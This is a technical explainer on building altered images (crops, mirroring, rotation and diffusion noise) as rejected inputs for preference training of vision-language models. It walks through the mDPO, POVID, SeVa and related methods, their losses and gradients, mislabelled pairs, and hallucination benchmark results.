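# Making altered images for vision-language preference training: cropping, noise, masking, inpainting and diffusion editing

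## Why preference training needs a second, altered image

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, usually a question, and produces text. These models often make statements that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. One common way to reduce hallucinations is to train on preference data, which pairs a better and a worse answer to the same question about the same image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argued in *MDPO* (2024) that a model trained only on such pairs can ignore the image. They added a second kind of pair, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes.

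Each image pair consists of the original image, which the answer describes, and an altered copy, also called the chosen and the rejected image. Training makes the answer more likely given the original than given the copy. Developers make the copy by cropping the original, adding noise, covering or removing a part, or repainting it with an image generator. These methods differ considerably in how much of the answer still fits the copy.

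Suppose a photograph shows a red mug to the left of a laptop on a desk. The question is "Where is the mug?" and the answer is "The red mug is to the left of the laptop." A good altered copy of the photograph makes this answer wrong, or at least unsupported, in a way the model can detect only by looking at the mug and the laptop.

### Direct preference optimization with an image

The training method behind nearly all of this work is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for text-only language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts from an already trained model and keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference model. For a vision-language model, each training example holds an image m, a question q, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The loss is

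$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|m,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|m,q)}\right]\right)$$

π_θ(y|m,q) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π_ref is the same probability under the reference model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the reference. Each logarithm is a log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. A log-ratio of +2 means the answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was. The loss falls as the preferred answer's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's.

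The image appears in every term of the formula, but the formula does not require the model to base its preference on the image. Suppose the rejected answer about the desk is "The red mug is to the right of the laptop, next to a notebook and a pen." The model can lower the loss by checking where the mug is, or by learning that answers with extra objects added at the end tend to be rejected, which it can do without the image.

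Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, put the same point as an identity. The gap between the two answers splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|m,q)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|q)} + \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|q)}\right]$$

The first term on the right is the preference the model would have with no image at all. The bracketed term is what the image adds. The DPO loss depends only on their total, so increasing the text-only term is enough to lower it.

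### How the experiments count hallucinations

Whether this happens in practice is an empirical matter, and most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks.

MMHal-Bench has 96 image–question pairs covering eight question types. GPT-4 grades each answer from zero to six and also judges whether it contains a hallucination. Papers report the average score and the hallucination rate, the share of answers that contain a hallucination. With 96 questions, a single answer moves the rate by about one percentage point. At rates near 55%, the sampling error is about five points, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

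In Object HalBench, the model describes photographs from COCO, a dataset with labelled objects, and most papers use 300 test instances. Both of its measures are called CHAIR. The response-level rate (CHAIR_s) is the share of responses that mention at least one object not in the picture. The mention-level rate (CHAIR_i), which some papers call the object-level rate, is the share of all object mentions that refer to absent objects. If a model says a desk holds a mug, a laptop and a phone, and there is no phone, the whole response counts against the response-level rate, but only one of the three mentions counts against the mention-level rate.

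AMBER uses about 1,000 images with detailed object annotations and needs no language model as judge. Its description task produces four scores: a mention-level version of CHAIR, a hallucination rate per response, a "cognition" score for hallucinations that people are also prone to, and coverage, which is the share of annotated objects that the response mentions. Higher is better only for coverage.

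Coverage matters because, as Feng and colleagues point out, CHAIR doesn't penalize short answers, so a model can lower its CHAIR rates by saying less. Their AMBER results show that a lower hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean a model recognizes objects better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, mentioned 78.0% of the annotated objects and hallucinated in 75.1% of its responses. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much weaker open model with 7 billion parameters, mentioned 51.0% of the objects and hallucinated in 36.4% of its responses.

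Numbers from different papers are also hard to compare. For LLaVA-1.5-7B before any preference training, Wang and colleagues list a response-level rate of 53.6% and a mention-level rate of 25.2% from earlier work, but measured 54.7% and 15.9% themselves. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons across papers.

### The experiment without images

Wang and colleagues tested the role of the image in preference training. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference examples from Silkie, a larger collection of comparisons between answers from 12 models. They did this once with ordinary DPO and once with every image deleted from the examples. They then compared the two trained models on MMHal-Bench, a test that includes images.

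The model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better. Wang and colleagues call the underlying problem "unconditional preference," meaning that the model learns which answers people prefer in general, regardless of the picture.

The result is striking, but there was little improvement for the images to explain. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowered its hallucination rate from 0.58 to 0.56, a difference of about two questions. The experiment also covers only one small model and one benchmark. However, two other findings in the same paper are consistent with the result. Giving ordinary DPO more preference data did not steadily improve Bunny. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary DPO raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 0.57 to 0.65, while reducing the response-level rate on Object HalBench from 54.7% to 49.0%.

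Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later looked for the same neglect in a different way. In *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, they trained LLaVA-1.5 on answer pairs and then tested it on 100 images, both intact and under heavy noise. Performance differed by only 9% between the two conditions. Plots of the model's attention showed most of the weight on the surroundings rather than on the object in the question. A model that still answers correctly when the image is barely visible must be relying on something else, most likely the wording of the question and what is usual in such scenes. The 9% figure does not measure how much of this habit came from the preference training.

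Feng and colleagues took 200 samples, removed the key visual content from each image, and compared LLaVA's internal representations of the originals and the stripped copies. The two groups largely overlapped, both in the base model and in a version trained with DPO. So the model was already insensitive to the missing content before DPO, and answer-only training did not fix this. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the model's answers would be, because the two groups can overlap even if each original differs from its stripped copy in a consistent way.

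Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured how much a model's preference for the better answer grows when it receives additional helpful context. They trained Qwen2-VL-Instruct-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with DPO and two of its variants, and found that the growth clustered near zero across 2,000 training examples. Their analysis of the loss agrees with the identity above in showing that DPO can drive its loss to zero even if the context contributes nothing. But they removed only a caption and kept the image. A caption repeats much of what the image shows, so a model that reads images well would also gain little from it. The finding therefore supports the general claim about DPO, but is weaker evidence about images.

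### The image preference loss

The remedy is to build pairs in which only the image can explain the preference. Wang and colleagues keep the question and the preferred answer, which from here on is simply y, and replace the rejected answer with a rejected image m', in their case a crop of the original. The image preference loss is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|m',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m',q)}\right]\right)$$

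Since the same answer appears in both terms, a general bias toward certain wordings cancels out. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) present this formula as the loss shared by several earlier systems. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, however, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) object that it does not follow from DPO's derivation.

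Developers normally add the image loss to the ordinary answer loss. In an ablation by Jiang and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two losses together worked better than either alone, and the image loss alone did worse than the answer loss alone. They made the altered images by adding noise to the regions that matter for the answer, and every run also included a small stabilising term. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 21.9% with the answer loss alone, 24.4% with the image loss alone and 13.4% with both. The MMHal-Bench scores, where higher is better, were 2.46, 2.34 and 2.69 respectively.

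Degrading the image does not help under every objective, though. Ko and colleagues use a related loss that makes the gap between two answers wider when the model has its full input than when the input is degraded. When they added noise to the image or removed it, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 2.5% to 1.7% or 1.6%, but the AMBER hallucination rate rose slightly, from 17.5% to about 18%. Removing the caption instead lowered the AMBER rate to 16.1%. They argue that the image is the main evidence for the answer, so a contrast that takes it away is poorly grounded.

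### What the gradient does

Write z for the quantity inside σ, that is, β times the difference between the two log-ratios. The reference model is frozen and drops out of the derivative, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{image}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\left[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y|m,q) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y|m',q)\right]$$

Training moves against this gradient. Each step therefore pushes the probability of the answer up given the original image and down given the altered one. The factor σ(−z) sets the strength of the push. It is large while the model has not yet separated the two images and shrinks as the gap opens, just as in ordinary DPO. With β = 0.1, some values look like this:

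| Log-ratio given m | Log-ratio given m' | z | Loss | Weight σ(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | +1.5 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.488 |
| +2 | −10 | 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.231 |
| +2 | −40 | 4.2 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The first row holds for every pair at the first training step, whatever the alteration. The model in training is still identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. The loss is the same for a barely trimmed photograph of the desk and a completely black rectangle. The model presumably already assigns the answer about the mug a lower probability when given the black image, but the log-ratios measure only change since the start of training, so any gap the reference model already had does not count. Lowering the loss therefore requires a wider gap than the reference model's, even where that gap was already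 wide enough.

The difference between easy and hard images shows up in the steps that follow. A black rectangle and a photograph produce very different activity inside the model, so a few updates can lower the answer's probability for the rectangle without changing it for the photograph. In the last row, the log-ratio is −40, which for an answer of 100 tokens (the word pieces that a model produces one at a time) means only that each token has become about a third less likely on average. By then the weight has dropped to about one thirty-fourth of its initial value, and the pair contributes almost nothing further. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this is why simple degradations helped little in their tests, since the model may learn to recognise them within a few steps and then go back to optimizing the answer preferences.

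A hard negative is an altered image so close to the original that the model has to use the relevant detail to tell the two apart. As in the second row, the two gradient terms are nearly equal and largely cancel, so the gap grows slowly and the weight stays close to one half. The model therefore keeps learning from the pair for longer. Wang and colleagues say the altered image must differ enough from the original to fit the answer less well, but share enough with it to be hard to distinguish.

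The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −5.5 give the same loss of 0.668 as +2 and +1.5, even though −5 means the answer has become much less likely given the correct image. Wang and colleagues observed that the preferred answer often lost probability under ordinary DPO, and Jiang and colleagues found that the rewards for both sides of a pair fell together. Both groups added a term that penalises the model when the preferred answer, given the original image, drops below its starting probability.

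### Three effects of an alteration, and the mislabelled pair

Everything so far assumes that the answer fits the altered image m' less well than the original. The loss includes no check for this, and m' counts as the worse image only because the developer assigned it that role.

Some alterations, such as noise or blur, reduce the information in the whole picture and make every object on the desk harder to recognise. If the effect is mild, the red mug is still visibly to the left of the laptop and the answer is still true, but a strong effect makes the answer a guess.

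Other alterations remove the evidence for the answer and leave the rest of the image unchanged. A grey box over the mug, for example, hides what is to the left of the laptop. An inpainting model, which fills a removed region with plausible content, can replace the mug with bare desk. The picture then looks complete, but the answer describes an object that is not there.

An alteration can also contradict the answer, for example by turning the mug blue or moving it to the right of the laptop. All the objects remain clearly visible, but a single detail makes the answer false. The altered image also has its own correct answer, such as "The blue mug is to the left of the laptop" after the color change.

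The same operation can belong to different categories depending on the answer. Mirroring the photograph makes "to the left of the laptop" false, but the mug is still red. Covering the mug with a grey box does not affect any statement about the laptop alone.

A pair is mislabelled when the altered image still supports the answer. Suppose the developer trims a strip of empty desk from the right edge of the photograph. The red mug is still to the left of the laptop, but each training step lowers the probability of saying so given the trimmed picture. A model that reads both images correctly should give the answer the same probability in each, which keeps z near zero and the weight near one half. The mislabelled pair stays near that weight for as long as the model is right about it, while the weight of easy pairs falls toward zero during training.

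The model can reduce the loss on such a pair only by using something other than the truth of the answer. Where it processes the two images alike, the two halves of the gradient cancel. The remaining gradient comes from differences between the images, such as the position of the edge, a slight change of scale after resizing, or the texture of added noise. Without learning anything about mugs and laptops, the model learns to use these cues as shortcuts and gives a true statement a lower probability whenever it detects one.

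Long answers make partly mislabelled pairs hard to avoid. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the loss applies to that product. If the answer also describes the laptop, the window and the chair, a box over the mug makes one sentence unsupported and leaves the others true, but the loss still applies to all of them. Cancellation reduces the harm to the true sentences as long as the model gives their tokens similar probabilities with either image. An alteration to the whole picture, such as heavy noise, offers less of this protection, but it also leaves fewer sentences clearly supported by the image.

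## Cropping and other geometric transforms: mDPO

In mDPO, published in June 2024, Wang and colleagues made altered images by randomly cropping the originals. This is one of the simplest methods, and it needs no image generator, object detector or second language model.

### The objective and its anchor

mDPO adds up three losses:

$$L_{\text{mDPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{anchor}}$$

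The first two are the answer loss and the image preference loss from the previous section. The third is

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,R(m,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

R(m,y_w) is the log-ratio of the preferred answer given the original image. An answer's reward is β times its log-ratio. The constant δ is the level the reward should exceed, and Wang and colleagues set it to zero. The anchor loss therefore falls below its starting value of 0.693 only if the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was before training.

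The other two losses depend only on differences, so they cannot enforce this. With β = 0.1, the anchor loss is 0.974 when the preferred answer's log-ratio is −5 and 0.598 when it is +2, so if the other losses are equal, the full loss is lower in the second case. The anchor encourages a positive reward but does not guarantee one, because a large enough reduction in the other losses can outweigh it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as forcing the reward to be positive.

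The anchor also limits the damage from mislabelled pairs. At the first training step, the gradients of all three losses have the same weight, one half. Each loss raises the probability of the preferred answer given the original image, and only the image loss also lowers that answer's probability given the crop. If the model processes the crop and the original alike, these two effects of the image loss cancel, but the other two losses still raise the answer's probability. A mislabelled crop is therefore unlikely to make a true statement less probable across all images, at least early in training. The greater risk is that the model learns to give true statements a lower probability when an image looks cropped.

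### Does the crop keep 20% of the image or remove it?

Wang and colleagues give the crop size as 0–20% of the original image. This could mean that the crop keeps at most a fifth of the image or removes at most a fifth, and the two readings give very different training data.

The paper's wording supports both readings. In a table caption, Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as lacking sufficient visual information, which fits a crop that keeps little. In the main text, they describe images with parts erased, which sounds more like removal. In *PaMi-VDPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied image preference training to video and also used a crop of "less than 20%" of the frame. They grouped it with alterations that barely change the content, so they apparently took the 20% as the share removed. Feng and colleagues write that mDPO uses a "completely uninformative" altered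 image. That does not match the mDPO paper on either reading, since even a small crop shows part of the scene.

Keeping at most a fifth is the more likely meaning, because the standard random-crop function in PyTorch, the software library that most of these projects use, takes a range for the share of the area to keep. Removing at most a fifth would also produce very many mislabelled pairs. Suppose that in the photograph of the desk, the center of the mug is 30% of the way across and the center of the laptop is 70% of the way across, both at half height. A crop with the same proportions as the picture that removes at most 20% of the area takes no more than about 11% off the width and the height. Both centers remain in every such crop, so the red mug is still visibly to the left of the laptop.

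If the crop keeps at most 20% of the image's area, it can rarely contain both centers, because that requires at least 40% of the width and so at least 16% of the area. If the size is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20% and the position is random, fewer than one crop in a hundred contains both. But about one in five contains the center of the mug, which leaves "The mug is red" true. So even on the more favorable reading, the share of mislabelled pairs depends heavily on the question.

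Developers normally enlarge the crop to the size of the original image, as *IRIS* (2026), a later preference-training method, specifies. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so a crop that keeps 10% of the area is about 106 pixels wide, and stretching it back to 336 makes it visibly blurry. The model can then use the blur as a shortcut to tell the crop from the original. Cropping the photograph at full resolution, before resizing it for the model, avoids much of this blur.

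### Results from 2024

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO and with mDPO, using the same preference data. On Object HalBench, Bunny's response-level hallucination rate was 44.3% with ordinary DPO and 27.0% with mDPO. LLaVA's was 49.0% with ordinary DPO and 35.7% with mDPO. With 300 descriptions per model, both differences are more than three times the sampling error. The differences reflect the combined effect of the image loss and the anchor, since ordinary DPO has neither.

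The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMHal-Bench are weaker. mDPO undid the damage from ordinary DPO, but it only lowered the hallucination rate from the starting model's 0.57 to 0.54, a difference of about three of the 96 questions.

Some of the improvement came with less complete descriptions. On AMBER, Bunny's coverage fell from 74.1% with ordinary DPO to 67.4% with mDPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage also fell, to 52.4%, although Feng and colleagues list a slightly lower 51.0% for that model before preference training.

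A rough calculation suggests that shorter descriptions explain only a small part of Bunny's gain on Object HalBench. Bunny's coverage on AMBER fell by about 9%. If the model also mentioned 9% fewer objects on Object HalBench, and each mention was as likely to be wrong as before, the response-level hallucination rate would drop from 44.3% to about 41%, but it fell to 27.0%. The estimate also assumes that errors are independent, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

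mDPO also did better than ordinary DPO on questions with false premises, which are one of the eight question types in MMHal-Bench. An example would be "What color is the notebook next to the mug?" when the desk holds no notebook. The right response is to point out the mistake, and a model that relies on the wording of the question tends to invent a color instead. This is the kind of error that image preference training should reduce, but the benchmark has only 12 questions of each type.

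Human judges also rated mDPO's answers as better than or equal to ordinary DPO's in 89% of cases and worse in 11%.

### Which answers each transform makes false

Cropping, mirroring and rotation change only where objects appear in the picture, or whether they appear at all. Whether the answer becomes false therefore depends mostly on what the question asks about. Suppose the desk also holds three pens, and the mug has "Monday" printed on it.

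| Answer | Small crop | Mirror image | Rotation by 10 to 80 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The red mug is to the left of the laptop." | Unsupported unless both are in the crop | False | True, but doubtful at steep angles |
| "The mug is red." | Unsupported if the mug is cut off | True | True |
| "There are three pens." | False if any pen is cut off | True | True |
| "The mug says Monday." | Unsupported if the word is cut off | True, but the letters are reversed | True, but harder to read |
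| "A desk with a laptop and a mug." | Often partly true | True | True |
| "There is no phone in the picture." | True | True | True |

Cropping affects the widest range of answers, because it can remove any object. It usually removes the evidence for an answer without contradicting the answer. Counting is an exception, since a crop that shows only two of three pens contradicts the answer "three". A long description of the scene almost always remains partly true after cropping, so the pair is partly mislabelled.

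A crop cannot add an object, so a true statement that something is absent stays true in every crop. The crops therefore cannot have directly taught the model to deny that a notebook exists, yet mDPO still improves on false-premise questions. The model may have learned from other answers to check that an object is visible before describing it, but the benchmark scores alone do not establish this.

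Mirroring changes far fewer answers, since it reverses left and right but leaves all objects intact. A mirrored photograph usually looks natural, so it offers few shortcuts apart from reversed writing. For the question about the mug's position, the mirror image is a good hard negative, and its correct answer is easy to write, "The red mug is to the right of the laptop." But mirrored pairs are mislabelled for questions about color or number, and for scene descriptions that never mention left or right, because the original answer is still correct. Turning the picture upside down has a similar problem. It reverses above and below, but a viewer who recognizes the upturned desk will still say that the mug stands on it.

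Rotation is less useful for the desk. *CHiP* (2025), another system for image preference training, includes rotation by a random angle between 10 and 80 degrees among the alterations it compares, and Feng and colleagues use the same range. If the mug and the laptop start side by side, rotation by an angle θ multiplies the horizontal distance between them by cos θ. This factor is positive below 90 degrees, so the mug stays on the same side of the laptop. Beyond 45 degrees, the vertical distance is larger than the horizontal one, and "to the left of" describes the picture poorly, though a viewer who corrects for the tilt would still accept it. Rotation also pushes the corners of the photograph out of the frame and leaves empty wedges, which the model can detect without using the mug's position.

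### When the model should ignore the transform

Developers have long used these operations for the opposite purpose. In ordinary data augmentation, they alter a training image but keep its label, so that the model learns to give the same answer despite the change. For example, *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) describes a method for image-recognition networks that fills a random rectangle in a training image with random pixel values. A network trained this way should still recognize a mug that is partly hidden.

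The image preference loss trains the model to make an answer less likely given the transformed image than given the original, whereas data augmentation trains it to answer the same way for both. The loss is appropriate when the transform makes the answer false or removes the evidence for it. Otherwise, the transform should not affect the model's answer, and the loss reduces the robustness that augmentation is meant to build.

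Ding and colleagues used video to test how much this matters. They call a mislabelled clip "false-rejected." For instance, playing a clip backwards makes an answer about the order of events false, but an answer about where the objects are stays true. They used GPT-4o to select 3,000 training examples whose questions depend on time, such as those about direction or speed. They then trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model that handles video, to prefer the original clips over copies with shuffled frames. They trained a second model the same way on 3,000 randomly selected examples.

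Training on the time-related questions reduced hallucinations and preserved the model's general abilities. Training on the random selection lowered the model's scores on general video benchmarks and made the loss unstable. This supports matching the transform to the question, but the two sets differed in other ways, and questions about time may simply be better training material for video models.

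Another of their results shows the kind of harm that mislabelled pairs would be expected to cause. VideoHallucer, a benchmark for video models, pairs basic questions about things that are in the video with questions about things that are not. After plain image preference training on about 10,000 examples, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.9% on the questions about absent content but fell from 84.1% to 75.5% on the basic questions. The model became better at rejecting false statements, but also more likely to reject true ones. Ordinary DPO also lowered accuracy on the basic questions, though only to 81.9%, so the altered clips are probably not the only cause.

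### Cheap crops and the role of chance

Cropping an image takes almost no computing time. The image loss takes more, because the model must also process the preferred answer with the altered image, but this is true however the altered image is made.

A developer can also draw a new crop on each pass through the training data. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they did. In the example above, about one crop in five still shows the center of the mug. If the developer makes a single crop of each image in advance, about a fifth of the pairs for "The mug is red" stay mislabelled throughout training. With a new crop at each of three passes, fewer than one pair in a hundred would be mislabelled every time. The average share of mislabelled crops stays the same, but the errors are spread over more examples. The frozen reference model has to score the answer again for each new crop.

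The main weakness of cropping is that it ignores the question and the answer, so chance decides whether the evidence disappears. Keeping a smaller piece of the image makes it more likely that the mug is gone, but also makes the result easier to recognize as a fragment. No single crop size suits both a question about one small object and a description of the whole desk.

Ding and colleagues tried to reduce the role of chance without editing the clips more carefully. They made two altered clips for each example, usually one from elsewhere in the same video and one with shuffled frames. They then measured how far each alteration changed the model's output, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d_i is the divergence for clip i, its weight in the loss is

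$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}$$

The clip that changes the output more gets more weight, on the assumption that it is less likely to support the original answer. The overall score on VideoHallucer rose from 48.5% before training to 51.1% with the plain method and 53.8% with the weighted one. Accuracy on the basic questions recovered to 82.8%.

Most of the improvement does not seem to depend on the weights. In an ablation, the weighted version improved hallucination results by 5.3 points over the starting model, while giving both clips equal weight improved them by 4.6 points. The formula may be part of the reason, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of 2. With two clips, this limits the larger weight to two thirds, so a clip that still supports the answer keeps at least a third of the weight.

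A developer could apply the same selection to several random crops of one photograph. This would work least well for a model that ignores the image. If the model describes the mug as red regardless of what the image shows, its output barely changes when a crop removes the mug, so the selection has little difference between crops to use.

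## Adding noise: POVID, SeVa and CHiP

A random crop may not remove the object that the answer describes. Noise covers the whole image, so it always reaches that object, but it only weakens the evidence. Some developers show the model a noised image and use the worse answer it gives as the rejected text in ordinary DPO. Others use the noised image itself as the altered image m' in the image preference loss.

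### The noise formula

The noise comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. To train such a generator, developers first go in the opposite direction and mix Gaussian noise into real images. A single step is

$$m_t = \sqrt{1-b_t}\;m_{t-1} + \sqrt{b_t}\;e_t$$

where e_t is an array of random values with mean zero and variance one, and b_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much noise the step adds. A sum of independent Gaussian values is again Gaussian, so any number of steps can be combined into one:

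$$m_t = \sqrt{\bar a_t}\;m + \sqrt{1-\bar a_t}\;e, \qquad \bar a_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-b_i)$$

Preference training uses only this formula and doesn't run a diffusion model. The noise adds no new objects to the picture. The formula is one weighted sum, so adding noise takes about as little computation as cropping.

### What "500 steps" means

The factor √ā_t is the share of the original image's amplitude, or contrast, that remains after t steps. It depends as much on the schedule (the values b_1, b_2 and so on) as on the number of steps.

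Image generators often use a linear schedule that rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. For preference training, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, chose a much gentler one:

$$b_t = \sigma(l_t)\,(0.005 - 0.00001) + 0.00001$$

They don't give the range of l_t. If it rises evenly from −6 to 6 over 1,000 steps, the two schedules compare as follows:

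| Step | Amplitude left, linear schedule | Amplitude left, sigmoid schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% | 86% |
| 700 | 8% | 59% |
| 800 | 4% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 29% |

The last step of the sigmoid schedule leaves about as much of the image as step 500 of the linear one. A developer who copies "500 steps" from a paper but uses a different schedule could therefore train on very different images.

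The main text of *CHiP* gives 500 steps but no schedule. It describes the noised images as blurred versions that keep much of the visual information. That description fits the 86% figure better than the 28% figure, but it doesn't establish which is correct, because large shapes survive at either level.

This happens because noise averages out over an area. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and the average of 196 independent noise values is 14 times smaller than a typical single value. Suppose the mug's color differs from the desk's by one standard deviation of the pixel values. At step 500 of the linear schedule, that difference shrinks to 0.28, while the noise per pixel is 0.96. Averaged over one square, the noise is only about 0.07, so the color difference is still easy to detect. The word "Monday" on the mug disappears because its strokes are only one or two pixels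 wide. An image encoder does not average this neatly, but small print and fine texture should still disappear well before large colored objects.

### Noise at answering time: visual contrastive decoding

Noised images had a role in this field before preference training used them. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed a method that leaves the model untrained and changes how it chooses each word. The model processes the question twice, once with the original image and once with a noised copy. If s(y|m) is the raw score of a candidate word before the model converts scores to probabilities, the new score is

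$$(1+\alpha)\,s(y|m) - \alpha\,s(y|m')$$

with α set to 1. Their example is a photograph of a black banana. As the noise increases, the model finds "black" less likely and turns to "yellow" and "green", the usual colors of bananas. Suppose "black" scores 3 and "yellow" 2.5 with the clean image, and 1 and 3 with the noised one. The new scores are 5 and 2, so the lead of "black" grows from 0.5 to 3. A further rule excludes any word whose probability given the clean image is less than a tenth of the top word's, which keeps the subtraction from promoting nonsense.

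Leng and colleagues also tested how noise affects errors, using POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Half of the objects asked about are absent. LLaVA-1.5 performed worse as the number of noise steps rose. Noise also made models more likely to invent objects that are common in the training data or that often appear alongside the objects present. Later methods built on this finding by using noise to produce rejected answers.

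The benefits of the decoding method itself are less clear. On the hardest POPE questions about COCO images, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 80.9%. But recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3% while precision fell from 83.1% to 79.5%, which implies the model said yes to about 22% of the absent objects, up from about 15%. InstructBLIP, another open model, improved as intended, with its rate of false yes answers falling from about 27% to 20%. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) later argued that contrastive decoding fails to mitigate object hallucinations.

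Leng and colleagues' text also illustrates the problem with schedules, as it gives a constant noise value of 0.1 per step. Taken literally, this leaves less than a tenth of the image's original amplitude after 44 steps and about 0.5% after 100.

### POVID: provoking a hallucination during training

In February 2024, four months before mDPO, Zhou and colleagues introduced POVID, which uses noise to produce rejected answers. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 17,000 examples from the instruction data that LLaVA had already learned from, using the existing answers as the preferred ones.

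POVID's rejected answers come from two sources. In the first stage, GPT-4V, a commercial vision-language model, rewrites the correct answer to include plausible errors, such as an object that often appears in similar scenes, a wrong relation or a wrong color. The second stage adds answers that LLaVA, the model being trained, produces from an image noised to step 500. POVID generates these answers afresh during training because the model's typical errors change as it learns.

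It does so one token at a time. At each position, the model receives the noised image and the correct answer up to that point, and its most likely next token goes into the rejected answer. For the photograph of the desk, the model may continue "The red mug is to the" with "right". The next prediction still uses the correct text, including "left", so one error does not lead to others. The rejected answer therefore matches the correct one except where the noise changed the model's most likely token.

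Let y_t be GPT-4V's altered answer, y_n the noise-induced one and m_k the noised image. With R(m,y) for the log-ratio of answer y given image m, as in mDPO's anchor, the loss is

$$L_{\text{POVID}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,R(m,y_w) - \beta_1\,R(m,y_t) - \beta_2\,R(m_k,y_n)\big)$$

The last term scores the noise-induced answer with the noised image, so both the text and the image differ from the preferred side. Zhou and colleagues point out that much of the text is the same in both answers. Where the answers share a correct word, the loss raises its probability given the clean image and lowers it given the noised one. On those tokens, POVID already has the same effect as the image preference loss, although Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to correct bad answers.

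In an ablation by Zhou and colleagues, noise-induced rejected answers reduced hallucination, but less than the errors written by GPT-4V, a stronger model. Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a response-level hallucination rate of 66.8% on their CHAIR test. Noise-induced answers alone reduced it to 50.4%, GPT-4V's answers alone to 39.6% and both together to 31.8%. Zhou and colleagues say that image distortion improved results on every benchmark, but in their table the POPE score fell from 85.9 to 85.2 when they used distortion alone.

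The size of the gain also depends heavily on the test. Jiang and colleagues list a hallucination rate of 48.1% for POVID on Object HalBench, against 53.6% for the model without POVID training. That is a reduction of 5.5 points, whereas Zhou and colleagues report a reduction of 35 points on a different test.

### SeVa: two answers from the same model

SeVa, introduced in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), removed the need for GPT-4V and for correct answers. The model answers each question twice, once with the original image and once with a distorted copy. The first answer is treated as preferred and the second as rejected. SeVa discards a pair if the two answers are identical and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO, using only the original image.

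SeVa doesn't use the distorted image in the loss, so the model can't learn to recognise noise. But both answers are paired with the same image, so SeVa keeps the weakness of ordinary DPO, where the model can lower the loss by learning which wording to prefer.

SeVa also assumes, without checking, that the answer to the clean image is better. If LLaVA misreads "Monday" as "Sunday" on the clean mug and gives "Monday" on the distorted one, SeVa trains the model to prefer the wrong answer. If the answer to the distorted image is "The mug is on the laptop's left", the pair passes the filter because the two answers are worded differently, and training lowers the probability of a true statement.

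Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with rejected answers from six kinds of image distortion. They evaluated the results on several benchmarks, including MM-Vet, a set of varied questions that GPT-4 grades.

| Distortion | MM-Vet score | POPE score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.5 | 85.9 |
| Random mirroring | 33.7 | 86.7 |
| Random crop, resized | 33.8 | 86.8 |
| AutoAugment, a set of standard image changes | 35.0 | 86.5 |
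| Weak noise | 37.2 | 86.7 |
| MoCo recipe, a mixture of changes | 37.0 | 86.6 |
| Strong noise | 34.6 | 86.6 |

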